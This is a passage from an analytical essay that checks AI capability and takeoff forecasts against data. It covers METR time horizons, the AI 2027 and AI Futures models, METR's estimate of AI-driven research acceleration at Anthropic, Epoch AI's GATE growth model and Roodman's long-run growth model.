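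Since then, the horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the 50% horizons. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. A superexponential curve would produce this pattern, but so would a move to a new, constant growth rate after AI companies found a better training method in 2024.

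The estimates also depend on the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. METR attributes the change to lower scores for old models and higher ones for new models. GPT-4's horizon fell by a third to a half or more, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, METR had timed human attempts for only five and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of period matters too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's fit to the old tasks for the whole period since 2024 gave a doubling time of 109 days, shorter than either.

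In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it can be compared with extrapolations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025:

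| Extrapolation | 50% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 9 hours |
| AI 2027's exponential curve, 4.5 months | 25 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 29 hours |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, 4.5 months at first | 60 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 140 hours |

The long-run exponential is far too low. The measured value lies between AI 2027's two curves and differs from each by a factor of about 1.5, while METR's intervals for long horizons are much wider than that. If the comparison ends two months earlier, to allow for the delay between a model's release and its measurement, the two curves give 18 and 35 hours, which slightly favours acceleration. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, slightly favours the exponential, because a superexponential trend should have brought it below the earlier 89 days. METR's data therefore support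 faster growth than the 2019–2025 average, but they don't show whether doubling times are still getting shorter.

METR fits an exponential. It explains on its results page that, in data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is weaker evidence against the AI 2027 curve than it seems, because that curve looks much more like an exponential than an ordinary hyperbola does until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. Halving the time left before that point doubles the horizon on an ordinary hyperbola, but multiplies it by almost 100 on the AI 2027 curve.

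All of these figures come from tasks that a computer can grade. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also tested AI on open-ended work, where the results were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

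The gap may be very large in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to compare 80% horizons on the companies' own research tasks with an estimate of the METR horizon based on other benchmarks. The benchmark estimate for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, shorter than the 15 minutes from which the AI 2027 model started.

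An 80% horizon on real work is a harsh measure, because some of the tasks people give to AI may be impossible. If a tenth of them are, AI has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam lists this among the objections to his comparison. Still, the model relies on a horizon on METR's tasks as a proxy for the ability to replace a company's engineers, and a gap of 100-fold or more is as large as the difference between Jurkovic's target and Lifland's. Raising the target by another factor of 100 would delay the forecast by two and a half years on an exponential curve with a 4.5-month doubling time, but by four months on the superexponential curve, starting from Lifland's target of ten years.

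## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The worst bug in the AI 2027 code was in the part that represents AI helping with research. The models below are mainly about that help. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, and modellers try to work out whether this cycle speeds up or slows down.

### When each doubling takes less time

Suppose a company has a fixed supply of chips and AI does all its research. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work the company gets out of each chip, and let *I* be all the research it has done so far. A common assumption in the economics of innovation is a power law:

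*S* ∝ *I*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling the accumulated research doubles efficiency *r* times, so one doubling of efficiency requires multiplying the accumulated research by 2^(1/*r*). After that doubling, the same chips do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

When *r* is above 1, the ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates, because the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

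| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 1,500 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | Never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

When *r* is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date, as the time horizon does in the AI 2027 model. A modeller has to add a limit to keep these draws meaningful. When *r* is well below 1, the feedback soon has little effect, and progress depends on buying more chips.

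### Davidson and Houlden's model

Tom Davidson, who built the full takeoff model, and Tom Houlden used this approach in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress that comes from better algorithms and data alone. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research, holds the supply of chips fixed, and has three uncertain inputs:

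| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress at the start, compared with the recent rate | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 tenfold gains | About 10 |

Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of each range, so about 58% of draws start with *r* above 1. The range for *r* is so wide that, in the table of doublings, ten doublings take eleven weeks at the top of it and 1,500 years at the bottom.

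They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall rate, and they attribute about half of that progress to software. Software alone would therefore have to make about six years of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

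Without the limit on software, a draw with the middle values of the other two inputs would reach infinite efficiency in eight to nine months. The limit also directly affects the 20% result, because around half of the draws leave room for less than ten years of progress, however strong the feedback. The modellers chose the range for the limit partly by comparing AI training with how efficiently people learn, but nobody has measured the actual limit.

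The 60% result depends mostly on the guess about the initial speed of software progress, and little on the feedback. If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, every draw that started at more than six times the recent rate would produce more than three years of progress. With a range of 2 to 32 times the recent rate, that is 60% of draws. Including the feedback changes this figure little because the draws that accelerate and the draws that slow down roughly cancel out.

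### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its replacement for the AI 2027 model in December 2025. It covers both the arrival of AGI and the takeoff, in three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if the price were firing all its human programmers.
2. AI improves at research taste. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best human and who makes all the human researchers obsolete.
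3. AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The same equations apply to all three stages. Human and AI labour combine with compute for experiments to produce better software. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments. Automating coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Choosing better experiments still helps then, because the company gets more out of each one.

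The project therefore asks whether research taste alone could sustain an explosion. It calculates how long each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take compared with the one before, with no further gains from coding or chips. Three inputs determine the ratio:

- how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
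- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

With median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of draws the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where each takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Acceleration is more likely with Davidson and Houlden's inputs, at 58%, but the two models measure somewhat different things. Davidson and Houlden convert software gains into extra parallel workers, while the AI Futures Project thinks the quality of research decisions is a more natural measure.

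The other 62% of draws can still reach superintelligence, because companies in the model can keep adding chips. With Lifland's inputs, the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence took less than three years in 43% of draws. Lifland raised this to 60% by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips.

### A missing assumption about diminishing returns

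While building the new model, the forecasters found a mistake in the old AI 2027 timelines model, which had the implicit assumption that software research does not get harder. Under that assumption, if AI doubled the speed of research and gave no further speedup, software would keep improving at twice the normal rate forever.

With diminishing returns, permanently doubling research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose human research effort grows exponentially, so that accumulated research does too, and AI then permanently doubles the effort. The growth rate of accumulated research doubles at first. By the time the underlying human effort has doubled, the growth rate is only a third above normal, and it eventually returns to normal. The company stays ahead of where it would have been without AI, but its lead stops growing.

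A forecaster could have found this by running the model with AI help held constant and looking at the growth rate. Checking arrival dates would not have been enough, since many combinations of inputs could produce the same dates.

With median inputs, the new model predicted superhuman coding in December 2031, about five years later than the old model with its superexponential curve. Weaker effects from early automation accounted for about two of those years, because of both the diminishing returns and lower estimates of how much early AI would help. Slower growth in chips and staff, the limited supply of computing power for experiments, and revised inputs each accounted for another year.

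### The 2026 updates before November

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

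In the simplest version of the August method, which extrapolates the speedup of programmers, the excess over normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The final forecasts, which combine several methods with judgement, were still far apart:

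| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their inputs, so that they wouldn't steer the model towards what they already believed, except that Lifland looked at the results of the simple speedup model first. Avoiding the results makes a prior predictive check harder, because the check requires looking at outputs. A forecaster can guard against steering and still run the check by writing down the inputs first and recording any later changes separately.

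The August update also corrected the simulation of takeoff. Previously, a new algorithm immediately improved the simulated AI doing the research, but in reality the company first has to train a model with it. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading model's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Training time matters most in the fastest draws. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes three months and each later one takes 30% less time than the last. Twenty doublings then take just under ten months, as do twenty thousand. If training prevents any doubling from taking less than a month, the first four doublings take as long as before, but twenty take almost two years, and research speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Building this physical constraint into the equations is better than deleting the draws that violate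 it, because a draw with strong feedback can still describe a possible future once training takes time.

### Halstead's corrections

Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's outputs in three ways in August, each for something he thought the model lacked.

He first drew a maximum takeoff length for each simulated future, choosing with equal probability between two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. Takeoff here runs from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He shortened any takeoff that was longer than its maximum. He did this to allow for AI speeding up the design and production of chips, which he thought would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

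The maximum enforces economic consistency, because a company with an AI that can do all its coding would be unlikely to leave chip research to people for the next decade. But the correction is weaker than Halstead's own argument supports. Half the time the maximum is ten years or absent, so takeoffs longer than five years remain. If the model gave such takeoffs a 40% chance without the maximum, they would still have a 20% chance with it.

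Halstead also imposed a minimum takeoff length of six months on a randomly chosen quarter of the draws. Real research has more steps than the model, and some have to wait for others. Training time had been one such step, and the forecasters suspected there were more. The minimum represents a physical limit on how fast a sequence of steps can go, though six months is a guess. It doesn't apply to the other three quarters of the draws, so a 20% chance of a takeoff shorter than six months would fall only to 15%.

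Both corrections change a draw's final date without changing the events that lead up to it. They also create artificial clusters at exactly six months and at two, five and ten years. The uncorrected draws are therefore the better choice for studying what happens during a takeoff.

The third correction lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead made it because he thought the model's forecasts were overconfident and that unknown problems would cause delays. It doesn't enforce any of the constraints, since no draw had produced an impossible result. Halstead reweighted the draws to fit his new arrival dates, which kept the model's link between early arrival and fast takeoff.

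### Research that cannot be divided

The economist Philip Trammell argued in 2026 that models of this kind leave out limits on dividing up research work. Such limits would matter most for Davidson and Houlden's model, in which better software counts as more workers. If a tenth of the work on a project consists of steps that have to follow one another, a million extra workers who think at the same speed could finish the project at most ten times as fast.

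Estimates of *r* already include part of this effect, because they come from periods when research teams were growing and getting in each other's way. But human research teams don't grow a thousandfold in a year, as an AI workforce might, so we can't tell from past data how well such a workforce would divide its work. AI that thinks faster would also finish sequential steps faster, at least those that don't involve waiting for an experiment. Trammell's objection therefore applies most to draws where the gains come mainly from having more AI workers rather than faster ones. Halstead's six-month minimum is a crude allowance for the same problem.

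### What happened in November 2026

The August corrections to the speed of takeoff all concerned events that had not happened yet. Three months later, the forecasters got a measurement of something the model had already predicted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, assessed whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

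Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The calculation is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which takes 80% of the excess over normal speed in METR's main estimate of 1.9. In the August forecasts, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 or more by November.

Box's test is meant to detect failures of this kind. This one result at the 4% level matters because AI's effect on the speed of research is the central quantity in the model, and the result was even less likely under the other two forecasters' distributions. It would mean little if the forecasters had picked it from dozens of predictions, because a good model will miss a few.

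In August, the project had judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. The 1.7 figure put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. Other people were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised and thought the companies' statements had pointed to such an acceleration.

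### Why doubling progress is hard

A 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold speedup of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

Chips provide part of the growth in effective compute. If their contribution stays the same, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. With Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.6-fold a year from computation and 3.0-fold from algorithmic progress, algorithms have to improve 3.2 times as fast.

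Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. She calculates that making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires a labour speedup of 4 to 9 times. Ideas then run out faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speedup, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

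Given Epoch AI's growth rates, the 1.7-fold acceleration implies that algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. By Cotra's method, that requires at least a sixfold speedup in labour. Kokotajlo's simple model from August would have predicted a speedup of about 2.5-fold for programmers by mid-November. Coding is only part of research labour, but the estimate is more than twice the forecast.

The square root is an assumption, and the staff's agreement is weak evidence for it. Staff have previously given much higher figures than outside estimates, and an earlier METR study found that programmers overestimated how much AI was helping them.

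### The filtered forecast

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the draws in which AI-driven acceleration was about 1.7 in November 2026. In those draws, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
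| Speedup of research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported speedup of staff grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the forecasters include uncertainty about the inputs. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they appear in a list.

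The forecasters next added a second observation, an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2 in May 2026. The forecast became slower, even though a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast. The excess over normal speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months.

This happens because the model assigned a very low probability to an acceleration of 1.7 by November, so the draws that survive the first filter are mostly ones in which AI took off abruptly. In a draw that was at only 1.1 in May, the excess over 1 had to double every 2.1 months to reach 1.7 by November. Three more months at that rate would bring the acceleration to 2.9 by February, compared with 2.3 at the slower rate. The May observation removes such draws and keeps ones in which the rise started earlier and was less steep.

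One weakly supported number from May could therefore change the forecast noticeably. Todd also judged, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. That judgment is consistent with a figure like 1.2 but too imprecise to confirm it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests an earlier start, since METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

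The filtered draws can also be checked against AI's research taste, which in the median draw already matched a typical human researcher's in September 2026. Halstead had cited preliminary results from a company called P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. The weak results in METR's open-ended tests suggest that AI's taste had not reached a typical researcher's level. If its taste in open-ended research is still well below that level, the median filtered draw gets the right acceleration for the wrong reason, and February 2027 is too early.

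The forecasters settled on some point in 2027 as their final answer, rather than February. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also looked for the cause of the model's failure in its inputs and structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

### How good is the 1.7?

METR's main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or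 that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guesses 80%, and its broader judgement is that AI caused most of the acceleration, which would mean a share of at least 50%. The next table shows the AI-driven part at both 80% and 50%.

| Estimate of total acceleration | AI-driven part at 80% | AI-driven part at 50% |
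|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

If the true value is 1.3, the result is close to what Greenblatt expected. The two numbers behind the 1.7 also describe different periods. The 1.9 is an average over about a year, while the 80% refers to the acceleration at the end of it. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. If AI's contribution was only 1.2 in May, those causes must have been important for much of the year, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell when they stopped.

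METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Better training methods might explain it. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Two straight lines with a break between them predicted those three measures best. Better methods can produce such a break without AI speeding up research. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

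Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR disclosed this and added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important number here. That judgement deserves considerable weight because METR had unusual access and took no payment from Anthropic, but METR called its own uncertainty high and would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3.

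A forecaster should not treat such an estimate as an exact observation. Suppose a model's median for the AI-driven acceleration was 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.24 to 2.6 when 80% of the excess over 1 is attributed to AI. If that is an 80% interval around an estimate of 1.7, and the excess is lognormal in both cases, combining the model's prior with METR's estimate gives a median of about 1.4. The chance of 1.7 or more rises to only about 9%. Filtering on exactly 1.7 assumes that METR's estimate is right and the model's prior was wrong.

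Someone who distrusts the model's prior has good reason to move further than 1.4, since the model's dates had already been revised several times. They also then have less reason to trust its predictions for the months after November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That makes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 more plausible, but it is weak support for February specifically.

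If METR's estimate is right, it is also evidence against some of Davidson and Houlden's draws. In the lowest draws, software improves only twice as fast as normal once AI does all the research. But a 1.7-fold acceleration already requires software to improve about 2.5 times as fast as normal while people still do much of the work. Fewer than one in ten draws start below 2.5 times the normal speed, so removing them would barely change the results.

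## Models of economic growth under AI automation

Models of AI research usually take funding for chips and staff as given, while in a growth model that funding depends on how much the economy produces. Most published results from growth models of this kind come from a single run, with one chosen value for each input. A single run can show that those values lead to something impossible or already disproved, but not how often that would happen across all the values a modeller considers possible.

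### How GATE works

Epoch AI's GATE starts in 2025 and repeats three steps:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research on better chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute.
2. Some of the compute trains AI that can do more of the economy's tasks. The rest runs copies of that AI, which GATE counts as digital workers.
3. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, and part of it goes into the next round of investment.

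An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize a typical household's lifetime welfare. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold.

*GATE* (2025) assumes that AI can already do 10% of tasks and that automating all of them takes 10^36.5 effective operations. The first new tasks need about 4 × 10^30, and each tenfold increase in effective compute beyond that automates another 15% of tasks.

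The tasks complement one another, so an economy with unlimited software and no extra plumbers soon runs short of plumbing. A substitution parameter, ρ, controls how far the unautomated tasks hold back growth. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. The economy's effective labour then rises to this multiple of its level without AI:

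(1 − *f*)^(1/ρ − 1)

| Share of tasks AI does | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 64 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 345 | 16 |

Users can set ρ between −0.2 and −5. The default of −0.65 is roughly the midpoint of estimates that range from −1.2 to −0.15 and describe the whole economy rather than individual tasks. Most of the spread in the table's bottom row therefore comes from uncertainty about ρ alone.

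### The default run and the record

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give the default results for investment and growth.

| | GATE's default run | Actual figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 | $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product | About $400 billion of capital spending by the large American cloud companies, or 0.3% |
| Growth of gross world product | 23% in 2027 | About 3% a year from 2023 to 2026 |

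The default investment is about 60 times the actual figure. It would take nearly all of the world's savings, which the GATE paper puts at 27% of output, and leave almost nothing for houses, roads or ordinary factories. The paper estimates that AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024, so the planner raises spending more than a hundredfold in a year. The default was a little lower, at 20% of world output, in Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025).

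Growth of 23% would add about $28 trillion to world output in one year, nearly as much as the United States produces. Potlogea and Ho call such growth extremely unlikely. A draw from the prior with that much growth in 2027 would exceed any reasonable limit on output for that year.

GATE's growth forecast depends on how much is invested. In the default run, growth passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, which takes roughly 8 × 10^31 effective operations. About 2 × 10^29 would be enough if developers let the AI use as much computation on each task as GATE allows. GATE's largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25, and at the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year it would reach 6 × 10^27 by the start of 2027, below both thresholds. The default run has $25 trillion invested in 2025, which did not happen, so its forecast for 2027 was out of date by the end of the first simulated year.

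The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated AI could do their work. Bringing full automation forward by even one year is worth trillions. People who expect to be far richer should also be reluctant to save, and GATE includes this effect. If consumption per person grew as fast as output in 2027, the Ramsey rule with GATE's default preferences would give a real return of 5% + 1.45 × 23%, or 38% a year, compared with an actual US rate of around 2.5%. GATE doesn't calculate interest rates, but the paper lists them among the outputs that could help test a later version.

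Two of GATE's default inputs probably make automation arrive too late. Epoch AI took the requirement of 10^36.5 operations from Cotra's biological-anchors report, which assumes the algorithms of 2020, but GATE measures effective compute with the algorithms of 2025. If algorithms became about 240 times as efficient in between, the requirement should be nearer 10^34. GATE also starts with algorithms improving about twofold a year, whereas Epoch AI has measured a threefold rate. Correcting either input would bring automation forward and make the default growth forecast even less believable. Something else must therefore make the forecast unrealistic, most likely how easily the planner can turn a quarter of world output into useful computing power.

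### Three ways to slow the model down

Epoch AI added three optional settings that make the model less aggressive:

- **Research spillovers.** Investors treat each dollar of research on chips and algorithms as if it were worth ten cents, because competitors copy much of the result.
- **Investor uncertainty.** Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- **No job changes.** People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

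The first setting alone barely changes investment in 2025. The first two together lower it from 24% of world output to about 15%, or about $16 trillion, which is still 40 times the actual figure. With all three settings, world output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is about the rate the fastest-growing East Asian economies reached in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

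The uncertainty setting changes only what investors believe. In the simulated world, AI always turns out to be capable of every task, and investors find this out once automation passes 30%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% can't represent that belief with this setting. In the research setting, the planner makes one plan based on a mistaken view of research and keeps to it for decades, no matter how much better the research turns out than expected.

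### From one run to many

A prior predictive check of GATE would need a joint distribution for its inputs. The paper gives a default and a range for each one, and the website offers scenarios that set the inputs to their 5th, 50th or 95th percentiles. Setting every input to its 95th percentile does not produce the 95th percentile of the forecast. If four independent inputs matter equally and their effects add up, the chance of a result that extreme is about 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20.

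Numerical failures would also complicate the check. Epoch AI warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a strange result persists. Some implausible draws would therefore come from the solver. Discarding all failed runs could bias the forecast, because failures are more common at extreme inputs.

Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE before its release, ran the 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than his own median takeoff. He blamed "fatal assumptions" that, in his view, amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, and he didn't think he could correct for this by changing the inputs. The default run can be far too fast in 2027 and still leave out the rapid takeoffs he expects later. GATE produces a software intelligence explosion only if the whole economy grows by more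 than 1,000% a year, because AI affects growth only through the supply of labour.

The other outside review that Epoch AI published is much more favourable and recommends the paper for a leading economics journal. Its main criticism is that the model keeps ρ constant for decades. An AI may at first make experienced staff more valuable by assisting them, and later replace them. The reviewer also wanted the model to include new kinds of work, and taxes and subsidies on investment. Companies might even invest too much if each hopes to win a winner-take-all market.

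### What Epoch AI defends

Potlogea and Ho conclude that growth accelerates well before full automation, even with bottlenecks, and that the world may be investing far too little in AI. They present these as qualitative lessons and don't defend the exact figures.

The first lesson can hold even if the forecast for 2027 is wrong, because it concerns what happens once AI can do 30% or 40% of tasks, whenever that is. It also held under the stricter settings tested. The GATE paper notes that the model leaves out AI's contribution to technology outside AI itself, which would make growth faster. The constraints that slow growth were left out of the default settings, partly to avoid forcing the model towards a result chosen in advance.

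The second lesson is weaker. GATE calculates what a benevolent planner should do, so the large gap between $25 trillion and $400 billion is not necessarily an error and could mean that investors are too timid. Potlogea and Ho suggest fear of regulation and taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and habit as reasons for the gap, but they can't identify the main one. They accept that investors may see flaws in the model that they themselves have missed. Spending has risen, as they recommended, from about $200 billion in 2024 to more than $600 billion in 2026, but investors could have had more ordinary reasons, such as growing sales of AI services.

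They conclude overall that a forecaster should put the chance of growth above 30% a year this century between 1% and 99%. This conclusion barely depends on GATE's default values.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, left AI out of his model and extrapolated from history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy, *y*:

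growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 32% less time. As with AI 2027's time horizons, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

time until infinite output = 1 ÷ (*B* × current growth rate)

Growth explodes in Roodman's model because a larger economy can support more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, partly in the hope that output would not reach infinity in some simulated histories. The shocks change the date of the explosion a great deal but hardly ever prevent it. Starting from 2019 output, the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. The median date for reaching it is 2047, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 16 years.

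Roodman calculated these figures directly from the fitted equation. He also simulated 10,000 paths from 2019 onwards to show the range of possible output at each date. Unlike GATE's default run, these simulations used a true input distribution. Each path had its own random shocks and its own values for the model's four parameters, drawn from a joint distribution estimated from the data. The distribution doesn't account for uncertainty about the equation itself, and choosing different data moves the median explosion date to 2041 or 2060.

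Every draw that explodes violates a physical limit, because infinite output is impossible. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, rather than as a literal prediction. He also simulated an economy that uses up its natural resources as it grows. Its output rises towards an explosion and then collapses to zero, so the same kind of feedback need not end in infinite output.

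The model's forecasts of ordinary growth are more informative about the model than the infinity it predicts. For output to explode in 2047, it must already have been growing by about 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, a year in 2019. Output actually grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period. At that rate, the formula would put the explosion in 2068. On the model's central path, output in 2026 is 67% higher than in 2019. Actual output has risen by only a little over 20%, partly because of the pandemic.

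In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tested his own growth model by fitting it only to the data before each date, simulating the path to that date, and recording where the real value fell among the simulations. This is close to Box's test, repeated through history. If the model were right, the real values' percentiles would be spread evenly. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The last four values, all since 1990, were low.

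The model tends to miss several periods in a row because its predictions don't depend on recent growth rates. After decades of slow growth, it treats the slowness as a series of unlucky shocks and predicts that growth will return to the long-term curve the next year. A model that included a lasting change, such as the worldwide fall in birth rates since the 1960s, could explain the slowdown without those shocks.

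The median predicted date of the explosion was 2031 with data only up to 2000, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, evidently as a joke, predicted infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That forecast has already failed, since the population growth rate had peaked by 1968.

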